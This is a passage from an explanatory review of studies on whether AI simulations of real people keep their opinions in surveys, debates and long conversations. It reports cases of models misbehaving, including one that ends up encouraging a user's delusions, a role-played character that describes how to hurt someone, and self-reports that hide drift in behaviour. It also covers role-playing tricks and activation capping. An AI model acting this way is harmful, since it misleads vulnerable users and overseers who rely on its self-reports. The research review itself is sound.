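The models recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific variance. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the models never saw, recovered 58%, so most of what the models missed was real, lasting differences between people. But many of the repeated questions were reasoning puzzles and hypothetical choices, so the 61% may understate how stable a conviction like Ruth's is.

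The models recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific variance on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the 29 questions outside that task. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that political questions were harder, so topic alone doesn't predict how well a model will do. The models may have done better on the policy questions because the records in Twin-2K-500 include party and ideology, which are good clues to many policy views. Those clues are misleading when a person's view is unusual for their party or ideology.

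Better use of the records would bring only limited improvement. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the Twin-2K-500 records and trained it on other people's answers to the target question. It explained 15% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5% for the language model. The records therefore contained information that the language model didn't use, but the statistical model still explained only about a quarter of the 61% that was stable. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another machine-learning method. Even after training on 650 people's answers to the target question, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

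In the mega-study, fine-tuning made the models' answers more varied but no more specific to each person. The typical spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the question-specific variance they recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. The fine-tuned models produced more extreme answers and more often assigned them to the wrong people. Anyone who checked only the spread would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had restored the minority views.

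### A better match in German data

*Synthetic Personalities* reports the highest correlation across people in these studies, 0.59, which is three times the figure in the mega-study. The set-up with that correlation had an accuracy of 0.767, not much above the mega-study's 0.748. A set-up with a different underlying model had the best accuracy, 0.788, but a correlation of only 0.502.

More data clearly helped. For one underlying model, the correlation rose from 0.265 with basic demographics to 0.504 with the full record of 766 answers. Choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing questions at random.

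The German result is encouraging for person-specific models in general, but it is weaker evidence about convictions. Only about 4% of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about migration, housing, work, income and other circumstances. The researchers also split the survey at random into answers for building the models and questions for testing them, so a model could be given answers to questions closely related to the ones it was tested on. Inferring someone's housing costs from their income and the size of their home is easier than inferring Ruth's view of wind farms from her environmentalism.

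The German study also shows how a strong view can weaken as the model is built. Asked whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, one respondent chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. In the written summary of her record, this became only that she does not react annoyed. With the full record, using the original questions and answers instead of such summaries made every underlying model more accurate. The mega-study found no significant difference between a summary and the full record, but its summary kept numerical scores and percentile ranks. A summary that says Ruth "opposes wind farms" would not show whether she answered 5 or 7.

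### What a survey at one moment cannot show

All of these comparisons measure how far the models fall short of matching people at the start. The researchers questioned people twice to check their consistency, but they didn't survey the models before and after months of conversations or updates. The results therefore don't show how long a model keeps its initial correlation, and a model that starts at 0.6 might lose it in a week while one that starts at 0.2 stays there for years.

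The averages also can't show whether a model has captured a rare view. If 2% of people share Ruth's opinion, a model could predict the wrong answer for all of them and still do well on the question overall. Researchers would need to identify those people from their own answers, ideally in two surveys, and report the model's accuracy for them separately.

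## Debates between simulated people

Surveys compare a person with their model at one moment. To find out whether a view changes during conversation, researchers give several copies of a language model different opinions, let them argue, and measure their opinions at intervals. They usually call each copy, together with the description of the person it plays, an agent. Most agents represent invented people, so researchers can't check their answers against a real person's. But these studies can show which way an assigned view moves, and in some, researchers change one thing at a time to find out why.

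### Partisans who drift toward the default

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on climate change, gun violence, racism and illegal immigration. The same model then played these characters. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old, but two small open models gave similar results.

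Each debate included a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent. The default agent, whose whole description was "You are an American", served as a baseline with no persona. Before the debate and after each round of replies, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so that they couldn't influence it. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings.

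The default agent's rating stayed roughly constant while the partisans' ratings moved toward it, mostly in the first round. On three of the topics, the default agent was closer to the Democrat, and the Republican moved more. On illegal immigration, the default agent favoured neither side, and both partisans moved toward the middle. If the partisans had simply been compromising, they would have met about halfway on every topic, wherever the default agent stood. With Mistral 7B, one of the small models, only the partisan further from the default agent moved much. This fits the theory's prediction that the views furthest from the prior lose the most.

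The drift continued when the researchers removed the default agent from the debate, but the Republican was still hearing a Democrat's arguments. When Republicans debated other Republicans, their ratings also became more moderate, even without the default agent, and the same happened when Democrats debated Democrats. An opponent's arguments can't explain these changes, because nobody in those debates was told to argue for the other side. Groups of like-minded people often become more polarised instead, as party supporters did in an experiment in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

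A follow-up with newer models, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), supports the general drift but complicates the result for like-minded pairs. It used five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and had a separate model score each contribution from 1 to 7 instead of asking the agents to rate themselves. The Republicans again tended to move toward the neutral agent, while the Democrats and the neutral agent stayed about where they were. One exception was the debate on gun violence, in which the Republican running on Llama 3.2 softened at first and then opposed gun control more strongly than before.

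When two Republican or two Democratic agents debated alone, they rarely became more extreme. In the Republican pairs, one agent typically dropped its assigned role and argued against the other. But when a neutral agent joined, the Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration, and the Democrats on gun violence and abortion. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that the neutral agent's presence kept the Republicans in role. The partisans also had instructions to win over the neutral agent, so having someone to persuade may explain part of the effect. Even if Ruth's model met only a fellow campaigner's model and the two agreed, her view could still change, and the instructions for the meeting could matter as much as who attended.

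The drift could also depend on whether the models are asked for a final answer. On most topics, the Republicans moved further toward the Democrats when the researchers announced a closing statement than when the debate continued. This is a problem for a model that stands in for someone at a meeting, because its final position may be the one that counts.

### Moving the end point by retraining the model

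If the underlying model's default position causes the drift, changing the default should change where the agents end up. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B. They used the model to help write 100 neutrally worded questions about politics, then collected 20 answers to each from an agent playing a Republican. They fine-tuned the model on these 2,000 answers, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card, and reran the debates with the original life stories.

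After this training, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged. The size of the effect depended on how much of the model the training could alter. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 before training to 5.1 with the lightest version and 1.9 with the heaviest. The heaviest version also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. A version with an extra stage, in which the model learned to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating to 0.4 with little loss of knowledge.

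The characters' descriptions were the same before and after training, so the new weights must have caused the new ratings. This is much stronger evidence than finding that agents tend to end up near the default. But it doesn't show when the weights had their effect. The training may have changed how the model played a Democrat from the opening question onward, as well as how far the Democrat moved during the debate.

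Brockers and colleagues looked more directly at the resting point in their experiment with Telegram messages about climate change. They sorted the messages into five levels of agreement, from −2 to +2, and fine-tuned a separate version of the Mixtral model on 725 messages from each level. In the debates, each version's prompt also stated the matching opinion. The researchers then estimated a separate attractor, or resting point, for each starting opinion.

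In the models without this training, agents told to strongly disagree that climate change is important did not have an attractor on the "disagree" side. Given enough exchanges, their stated opposition would fade to neutrality or turn into agreement. The fine-tuned agents with the same instruction did have a negative attractor, so their opposition had somewhere to settle. (Brockers and colleagues left Grok, one of their six models, out of this comparison because it showed almost no pull toward a default on climate change.)

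A description in the prompt may change where a simulated person's view starts but not where it settles, while fine-tuning can change where it settles. This suggests that a model of a particular person needs at least some training on that person's convictions. However, the evidence covers only one model and one topic. The seven hundred training messages came from many people who shared a stance, and most people have written far fewer clear statements of their opinion on any single issue.

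### How much of the movement comes from the conversation

Brockers and colleagues' equation separates the conversation partner's pull from the attractor's, and its full version adds agreement bias and anchoring. Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contains. To detect it, the researchers asked about each statement in both a positive and a negative form, such as "Humans possess free will" and "Humans do not possess free will". A consistent agent should reverse its answer, but one with a strong agreement bias agrees with both. Anchoring pulls the second speaker toward the first speaker's opening view.

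The simulated people held 25 conversations of five rounds for each pairing of opinions on each topic. The topics ranged from vaccination and the shape of the earth to whether pizza is better than sushi. Opinions shifted mostly in the first round or two. They moved toward positions close to the scientific consensus where there was one, and close to neutral on matters of taste.

The pull toward the default, which Brockers and colleagues call topic bias, explained more of the movement than any other factor in all six models. Interaction came second in most of them. Agreement bias was comparable to the main pulls in Llama 3.1 and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, while Qwen 2.5 tended to disagree instead. Anchoring explained very little.

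In the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, however, the conversation partner tended to have a larger effect than the default. These models also moved least overall, so the result doesn't show that better models are more open to persuasion. Brockers and colleagues point out that the effect of interaction looks relatively large in them partly because the pull toward the default was so small. The two agents running on Grok stayed about as far apart as they had started.

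The two more capable models kept to their assigned views better than the other four, which is mildly encouraging for Ruth's model. But capability may not be the reason, because the two also differ from the others in their training and in how their developers run them.

On some topics, the agents never took up the extreme opinions that the researchers had assigned to them, and gave milder answers even before any discussion. A study that compared only the assigned opinion with the final one would have mistaken this gap for drift during the conversation.

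### An equation for opinions in a network

Ruth's model would deal with many people, so a formula for two speakers is only a start. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents posting on a small social network. The agents used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with at most 8 billion parameters. The topics were climate change, gun control and vaccines. Each agent received a one-sentence stance, such as being "completely opposed" to a statement, and up to ten posts from the agents whose posts it could see. It wrote a private justification and then a post. A separate program scored each post from −1 (against the statement) to +1 (for it).

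To describe how the scores changed, they fitted equations of this form:

z(t+1) = s × z(t) + n × N(t) + k × z(0) + d × b

Here z(t) is an agent's view at step t, and z(t+1) is its view one step later. The weight s is how much of the current view carries over. N(t) is the average view of the agent's neighbours, and n is the weight of their influence. The initial view is z(0), and k is how strongly the agent holds on to it. This weight plays a similar role to the share of original data in the recursion for repeated updates. All the agents also move toward a fixed opinion b, whatever their own stance, and d is the strength of that movement. Probine and colleagues call b the bias. The four weights s, n, k and d add up to 1. The researchers also tried giving more influence to like-minded neighbours, but this made almost no difference.

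Because the weights add up to 1, the equation can be rewritten as a sum of pulls:

shift = n × (neighbours' view − own view) + k × (initial view − own view) + d × (bias − own view)

This is the equation for two speakers with one extra term, a pull back toward the initial view. The view stops moving when the pulls cancel out, which happens at

resting point = (n × N + k × z(0) + d × b) / (n + k + d)

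The weight an agent puts on its current view affects how quickly the agent reaches its resting point, but not where that point is.

For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the fitted weights are 0.653 for the current view, 0.018 for neighbours, 0.020 for the initial view and 0.309 for the bias, which is +0.675. Suppose that an agent starts at −1, complete opposition, among neighbours who also stay at −1. Its next view is

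0.653 × (−1) + 0.018 × (−1) + 0.020 × (−1) + 0.309 × 0.675 ≈ −0.48

A step later it is at about −0.15, and after a third step it is slightly above zero. It eventually settles near +0.49, although all its neighbours still hold its original view. If the neighbours average +0.6 instead, it settles near +0.57, so changing all their views makes a difference of only 0.08.

Gemma 3 on gun control is very different, because neighbours count for almost as much as the bias.

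| | Llama 3.1, climate change | Gemma 3, gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' share of the resting point | 5% | 49% |
| Initial view's share | 6% | 0.5% |
| Bias's share | 89% | 51% |
| Position of the bias | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Resting point if neighbours average +0.6 | +0.57 | +0.49 |
| Resting point if neighbours stay at −1 | +0.49 | −0.29 |

A Gemma agent that starts at −1 ends up against the statement if its neighbours' average opinion is below about −0.41, and for it if the average is higher. Even with firmly opposed neighbours, the agent would end up only mildly opposed.

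These examples hold the neighbours' views fixed, which is reasonable if the neighbours are people who won't change their minds. Neighbours that run on the same model drift too. According to the fitted equations, a whole group that starts at −1 ends up near +0.57 on Llama and +0.39 on Gemma. Allies who are drifting can't keep a simulated person's view in place for long, which could be why like-minded partisans in the earlier debates became more moderate together.

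On simulations that Probine and colleagues had kept out of the fitting, adding the bias term cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. Gemma's improvement was between those of Qwen and Llama, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly. The weight on the initial view never exceeded 0.04, even though the software repeated each agent's stance before every post.

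However, the bias term hardly improved predictions of how widely opinions were spread. The equation therefore describes shifts in a group's average opinion better than what happens to one dissenter. The resting points above are inferred from the fit, and nobody has observed them directly. The simulations lasted only about ten steps.

Probine and colleagues also warn against reading the bias as the model's own opinion. It may combine the model's default with the effects of the prompt, the usual language of the topic and the scoring method. For example, if the scoring program rated firmly worded opposition as only mild, the equation would show a drift that no reader of the posts would notice. Until an agent first posted, the program scored its instructions instead, so some of the early movement may come from the switch from instructions to posts.

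### How people compare

Some shift in opinion during a debate is normal, because real people influence each other too. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this shift using complete discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. The study covered 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified and whether news organisations report fairly. Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. They then met the other three members one at a time, and each meeting included writing a short public post and chatting for four minutes. Afterwards, they gave a final private rating.

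Chuang and colleagues built a model of each participant from their demographic details, initial rating and explanation, and first post. The models then held the rest of the discussion among themselves. The researchers measured convergence as the change in spread (standard deviation) from the participants' initial opinions to the group's final ones. A negative change means the group's members ended up closer together.

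They also fine-tuned three small models on what real participants had written at each point in their conversations. They then tested the models on new groups of people discussing either topics from the training data or new ones.

| Change in the spread of private opinions | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics, before fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
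| Familiar topics, after fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| New topics, before fine-tuning | −0.08 | −0.47 | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| New topics, after fine-tuning | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

People converged a little, and the models without fine-tuning converged roughly three to eight times as much. The pattern for public posts was similar but weaker, except that on new topics Llama's posts converged slightly less than people's. People also stayed at the ends of the scale more often than the Llama models without fine-tuning, which tended to move toward the middle.

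One participant distrusted mainstream news and still called it biased in the last round. The untrained model of this participant stated that its view had changed and moved from the lowest rating to the highest. The fine-tuned model ended at the lowest rating, where the person had started.

A group of models could converge exactly as much as the human group did while some of the models ended up on the opposite side from the people they simulate. After fine-tuning, the Llama models' final private ratings on familiar topics still differed from their own participants' ratings by almost one point on average, down from 1.8 points. The improvement is large, but one point on the six-point scale is the difference between "lean disagree" and "lean agree".

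Chuang and colleagues suggest that the untrained models converge because they respond too strongly to their partners. People moved toward their first partner's initial view, and the untrained Llama models did so more strongly. This seems to conflict with Probine and colleagues' fits, in which neighbours had almost no influence on the same Llama model. The settings differed, though, and a one-to-one chat may well have more influence than a feed of posts. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, a drift toward any moderate position will also look like a response to the partner, because someone at the end of a scale will usually have a partner closer to the middle. Comparing agents that start with the same view but meet different partners would separate this drift from the partner's influence.

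### When a minority's view spreads

A model's default can sometimes help a minority. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks and had them debate whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. A minority of 30 or 10 agents strongly agreed that it was, and the rest strongly disagreed. The networks ranged from those that linked agents only to the other side to those that linked them only to their own.

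When the agents ran on Llama 3.2, the minority's view often spread. When agents talked only with the other side, agreement became the most common position even if just 10 agents had started with it. That network gives the minority an unusual advantage because every majority agent hears only minority arguments. In more mixed networks, a minority of 10 had much less influence, and most opinions stayed on the negative side. When agents talked only with their own side, the original majority largely kept its position.

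Gemma 3 agents hardly changed their opinions in any of these networks unless the researchers also told each agent what its neighbours thought. Even then, a minority of 10 grew substantially only in the network where agents talked exclusively with the other side. The same information made Llama's minority spread further, including in networks where most agents' neighbours disagreed with the minority. Pressure to conform can't easily explain that result.

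Llama's tendency to agree is a more likely explanation. Cau and colleagues gave the minority the positive opinion because earlier work had found that models accept positive opinions more readily. Evenly split groups also moved toward agreeing with the statement in most of the networks. The study had no matching condition in which the minority disagreed, and it tested only the positive wording of the statement, so it can't distinguish a view about ships from a general tendency to agree.

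Unlike this minority, Ruth holds a view of wind farms that goes against the model's default. She is most like the agents who disagreed, and on Llama they often lost their view even when they made up 70% of the population. A lone dissenter would presumably find it even harder to keep their view.

Gemma was stable in Cau and colleagues' simulation, but Probine and colleagues found substantial drift in the same 4-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different topics and recorded views differently. In Cau and colleagues' simulation, the software stored each agent's opinion as a number and supplied it to the agent before each exchange. The number could change by only one step at a time, after an agent had explicitly accepted or rejected an argument. Probine and colleagues scored whatever the agent wrote. A model's tendency to drift may therefore depend a good deal on the system around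 it. The contrast is only suggestive, because Cau and colleagues tested a single topic, two small models and one network for each setting.

### From invented partisans to a real person

The finding most likely to apply to Ruth's model is that the underlying model affects where a view ends up. Changing the weights changed the agents' final views even when their descriptions stayed the same, and a person-specific model runs on the same kind of system. Agents also converged too much in *DEBATE*, where the descriptions came from real people. Ruth could expect her model's views to move somewhat toward the underlying model's default even among like-minded agents, at least on models like these.

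The size of the pull is much harder to generalize to Ruth's model. Probine and colleagues' agents had one sentence of conviction each, and the partisans' life stories were brief. Ruth's model could draw on twenty years of letters explaining what happens to a bog when a road cuts through it. An agent with no reasons beyond a party label may give way to arguments that Ruth answered long ago. None of these studies varied the amount of material about a person, so they don't show how much her letters would help.

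A check in *DEBATE* suggests that including a person's view in the prompt helps the model keep it. When Chuang and colleagues removed the person's initial opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, the fall in the spread of private opinions grew from 0.32 to 0.59. Some of the larger fall was present from the start, though, because they measured convergence from the people's own initial opinions, so a model that was never given its person's view counted as having moved away from it.

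Invented partisans also tend to hold typical combinations of views. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave each character the standard party position on all four topics, so each part of the description supported the rest. A partisan who moves toward the default must therefore move against the rest of the description. Someone like Ruth, who holds a view that doesn't fit her others, could be pulled away from it by both the default and her own environmentalism. None of these experiments tested this.

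An invented person also has no real counterpart, so there is no correct amount of persuasion to compare against. When a Republican agent concedes a point about climate change, nobody can check whether a real Republican in its place would have conceded it too. *DEBATE* allows that check, but only for discussions of about half an hour among strangers on assigned topics. Its participants had fairly varied opinions but were not selected for long-held or unusual convictions, which may be harder to change.

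Most of the models were also small, and none was among the most capable available in late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Grok showed low total movement, which is a reason to expect less drift in stronger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Finally, these agents started each debate from their original descriptions. A working model of Ruth might keep a record of its conversations, so its prompt for the next meeting could already include the concessions it made in the last one.

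## Experiments with long conversations

The simulated debates were short, and the agents in them discussed the view the researchers were measuring. Ruth's model mostly does longer, more routine work, and it might answer a hundred letters about membership fees and the car park before anyone mentions wind farms. Separate studies have tested how well a model keeps up an assigned character when nobody argues with it and what happens when somebody does.

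### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the conceited hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000. The models ranged from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each received a description of the character and an instruction to stay in role, even if asked whether it was an AI.

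Each conversation lasted just over 100 rounds, where a round is one message from the user and one reply. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about things like childhood memories and favourite books. In the other half, the user sent everyday requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers fixed all the user's messages in advance, so the user never argued with the character or reacted to its answers.

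Testing a character partway through a conversation may change what follows, because each test question becomes part of the conversation. Running a fresh conversation for every question would have taken too much computation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead saved each conversation and made copies that stopped at ten evenly spaced points, from the beginning to the end. They added one test question to a copy, recorded the answer, and removed both before asking the next question. This let them ask Gaston, for example, hundreds of questions at exactly the 45-round point of a conversation.

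The test included 44 open-ended questions about personality. A separate model scored the answers on five broad traits, including agreeableness and extraversion. The researchers compared the scores with the character's known profile and with those of the no-persona baseline, the same model after an equally long conversation in which it played no character.

The scores moved away from the characters and toward the baseline, especially in the conversations made up of everyday requests. Without the baseline for comparison, a growing distance from Gaston's profile could have meant only that the answers were becoming erratic. The wording also moved toward the baseline. At the start, certain words set a character's answers apart from the baseline's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. After the full conversation, the researchers found 41% fewer of these distinguishing patterns. The characters also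 became more cautious. One model playing Lestat described how to hurt someone when asked at the start, but refused after 102 rounds.

The longest conversations filled between 9% and 73% of each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the description still fit. Larger models stayed in character better, but their portrayals also weakened measurably.

The study scored replies only on whether they matched the character's background and manner. It did not score convictions, although the everyday requests included "Do you believe in climate change?" and a question about equal pay. A model of Ruth could therefore keep or lose her opposition to wind farms after a hundred letters, whether or not it still sounded like her.

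Famous characters are also a special case because the training data includes information about them. A model of Gaston can use that information as well as its prompt, whereas a model of Ruth would have only its prompt. Her prompt could, however, be much more detailed than the single paragraph that described Gaston.

Few people will have a conversation this long with a chatbot. The test conversations had more rounds than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. But a model that handles someone's mail for months could easily accumulate that much text.

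### What a model's own answers can miss

One way to check on Ruth's model is to ask it now and then whether it still opposes wind farms. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check could fail.

The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of people with strong, moderate or slight signs of ADHD. They chose ADHD partly because it differs from the typical behaviour that models tend to produce. Each model talked about its workday for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple questions and had instructions not to share opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, which gives a score from 0 to 36. Three other models, which hadn't seen the description, read the conversation and filled in the matching form for observers.

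| Signs of ADHD in the description | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Slight | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No description | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reported score of models with the strong description stayed almost the same throughout (+0.2), while their observed score fell by 3.5 points. The slight personas' scores barely changed, but they started so close to zero that they had little room to fall.

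The last row of the table works as a no-persona baseline. The strong persona's observed score was 16.1 points above the baseline at turn 6 and 12.2 points above at turn 18, a loss of about 24%. The moderate persona also lost about 24% of its distance from the baseline. This matches the proportional loss that the theory of repeated updates assumes, though two personas are too few to confirm the pattern.

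The baseline also shows that self-reports can be a poor match for behaviour. Models without any description rated themselves at about 15, roughly as high as models with the moderate persona did, but observers saw almost no signs of ADHD in them.

The self-reports probably stay stable because the description is still in the prompt. The questionnaire covers the same things as the description, so the model can use the description to answer. In open conversation, nothing directs the model back to it. Ruth's model might likewise answer in round 100 that it opposes wind farms, as firmly as it did in round 1, yet leave the objection out when it replies to a friendly letter from a developer. A monthly check of the model's stated views would not reveal this loss of expression.

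Self-reports aren't always so stable. In the simulated debates, agents' ratings of their own opinions moved within a round or two. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* also changed their answers to direct questions, but after much longer conversations, and they answered in their own words, which reveals more than a number does. A model's rating of its own opinion is probably least informative when the conversation has been unrelated to that opinion.

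The fall in observed behaviour has other possible explanations. The conversation may have moved away from situations in which ADHD shows. The observers also rated everything said so far, so they may have judged a long text differently from a short one. They agreed with each other less as the conversations went on. In an earlier check, five psychologists gave ratings very close to the models', but they rated short written accounts of a workday, not long conversations.

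The same team addressed some of these problems in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which used five models and nearly 4,000 conversations of nine exchanges each. The observers rated each third of a conversation separately, so the length of the text could no longer explain a decline.

In half of the conversations, the model chatted freely with a friend about its school day. The strong persona's observed score fell by 4.0 points, while its self-report again hardly changed. In the other half, the model answered fixed questions about three situations, such as listening to a teacher for half an hour or working in a group, each followed by two requests to explain further. Here the observed score fell by only 0.1 points. The difference was similar in conversations about a workday.

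So the observed decline is not inevitable, but it is unclear why the scripted and free conversations differed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that later parts of a free conversation may offer fewer chances to show the trait. In that case, the persona stayed intact, and the scripted questions only gave the model more chances to show the trait. But the questions could also have acted as reminders that restored a fading persona.

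The two explanations have different consequences for Ruth. If her correspondents have stopped writing about energy, nothing prompts her model to mention wind farms, and it has lost nothing. If a letter calls for her objection and the model leaves it out, the loss is real. A task that depends on the view without naming it would be a better test than a questionnaire or a free conversation. For example, someone could ask the model to draft the trust's investment plan after 10 letters and again after 100, and compare how much money goes into turbines.

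### When the default itself moves

In these experiments, characters drift back to the model's default as if it were fixed. But a model without a persona can also change its answers during a conversation.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked ordinary assistants for their positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. Models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer, arguing opposite sides for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used a particular method of persuasion, such as supplying relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases.

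These figures probably overstate how easily the models would change on a typical question. For the safety topics, the researchers chose requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. A choice between two options can also make a small shift look like a reversal. When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, the debates moved its rating by 29 points on average, which is still a lot.

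Models also changed their answers after reading, when nobody was trying to persuade them, though the effect was smaller. Six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, GPT-5 changed 13.5%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7%. The answers tended to move toward the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research, most changed fewer answers. Geng and colleagues think this is because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

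To test whether particular arguments caused the changes, the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question, using two models, six texts and ten questions. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. The overall slant of a text may therefore matter more than what it says about a particular issue. If Ruth's model had to summarise energy-industry reports for the trust, its position on wind farms might shift even if the reports hardly discussed them.

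Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions in 40.0% of cases, far more often than it changed its stated positions. GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often (54.7%) than its actions (40.6%). When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. Checking only stated positions can therefore overstate or understate the change in behaviour, depending on the model.

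Some conversations move a model away from its default without putting forward any opposing view. Lu and colleagues measured this movement inside the model. They averaged the model's internal activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played other roles. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and they could score any reply by how far its activations lie along it. A lower score means that the model is further from its usual assistant character and closer to playing someone else.

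Three other AI models simulated users in four kinds of conversation, each up to 15 turns long. The score stayed high when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but fell much further when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. In one case, the model Qwen 3 32B began by hedging about whether it was conscious and ended by encouraging the user's delusions, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

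A low score shows only that a model has moved away from the Assistant. The model may be adopting the user's beliefs, as Qwen seemed to do, or taking on some other character.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, so these shifts don't simply build up over time. A character can also revert to the default when the subject changes. In one conversation, Qwen's score dropped when the researchers told it to play a broker of inside information. After several requests for practical explanations, the score returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

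This fits the finding that models lose a character faster when handling everyday requests than when being interviewed. After a run of practical letters, Ruth's model may start to act like a general-purpose helper, and an angry letter about the bog may make it act like a campaigner again.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to hold a model near its default, which they call activation capping. At certain layers of the network, the software adjusts the activations as follows:

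new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant direction, h·v is the score and τ is the lowest score allowed. If the score is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 10 and the score is 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3 × v and the score rises to 10 (assuming v has length 1). In two models, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing tricks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on ability tests.

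This correction would be wrong for a model of a particular person, because it pulls the model toward the default. A version for Ruth would need a direction that separates her from the Assistant and captures her opinions as well as her manner.

### Arguing with real people

Ruth's model would deal mostly with people, who may be more or less persuasive than another model. Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how far the person and the model each move in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether apps should be allowed to sell precise location data.

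Two-thirds of the participants debated the topic with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their view. They chatted for at least ten minutes and sent at least five messages. For half of this group, the chatbot also had information about the person's background, opinion and reasons. Jiang and colleagues call this version "personalized", but it did not imitate the person. The remaining participants read a statement against their view and spent the time reflecting on it.

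| Average change on a five-point scale | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | no conversation |
| Chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot that knew the person | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These averages don't reflect the direction of the change, so they include people's ordinary wavering. People who debated the chatbot changed only slightly more than those who read a statement, and that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o changed considerably more than the people did. The average gap between person and chatbot shrank by about half, from roughly 3.5 points to 1.7. In 133 of the 166 conversations, the person and chatbot ended up closer together, and in 89 of those the chatbot accounted for most of the change.

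The personalised chatbot shifted 0.29 points further than the other one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies the shift, but the results varied so much within each group that this difference could be due to chance.

On average, GPT-4o moved closer to neutral but did not cross over to the person's side. It may have been yielding to the person, or it may have been returning to its own default, which is probably somewhere in the middle on a controversial topic. Both explanations predict the same movement because every participant disagreed with the position the researchers had assigned to GPT-4o. Pairing it with people who shared its assigned position would have distinguished between the two explanations.

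What people said seems to have made some difference. About 40% of their emotional appeals were followed by a change in the chatbot's stance, and personal stories were also among the most effective strategies. But people chose when to tell a story or appeal to emotion, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The participants also underestimated how far the chatbot's position had moved. Ruth's correspondents may be no better at noticing that her model has softened her views, and those who disagree with her have little reason to complain.

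### Possible causes of the drift

One explanation is that the description of the person influences the model less as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots instructions and had them talk to each other. They found that the chatbots departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, which they attribute partly to attention decay.

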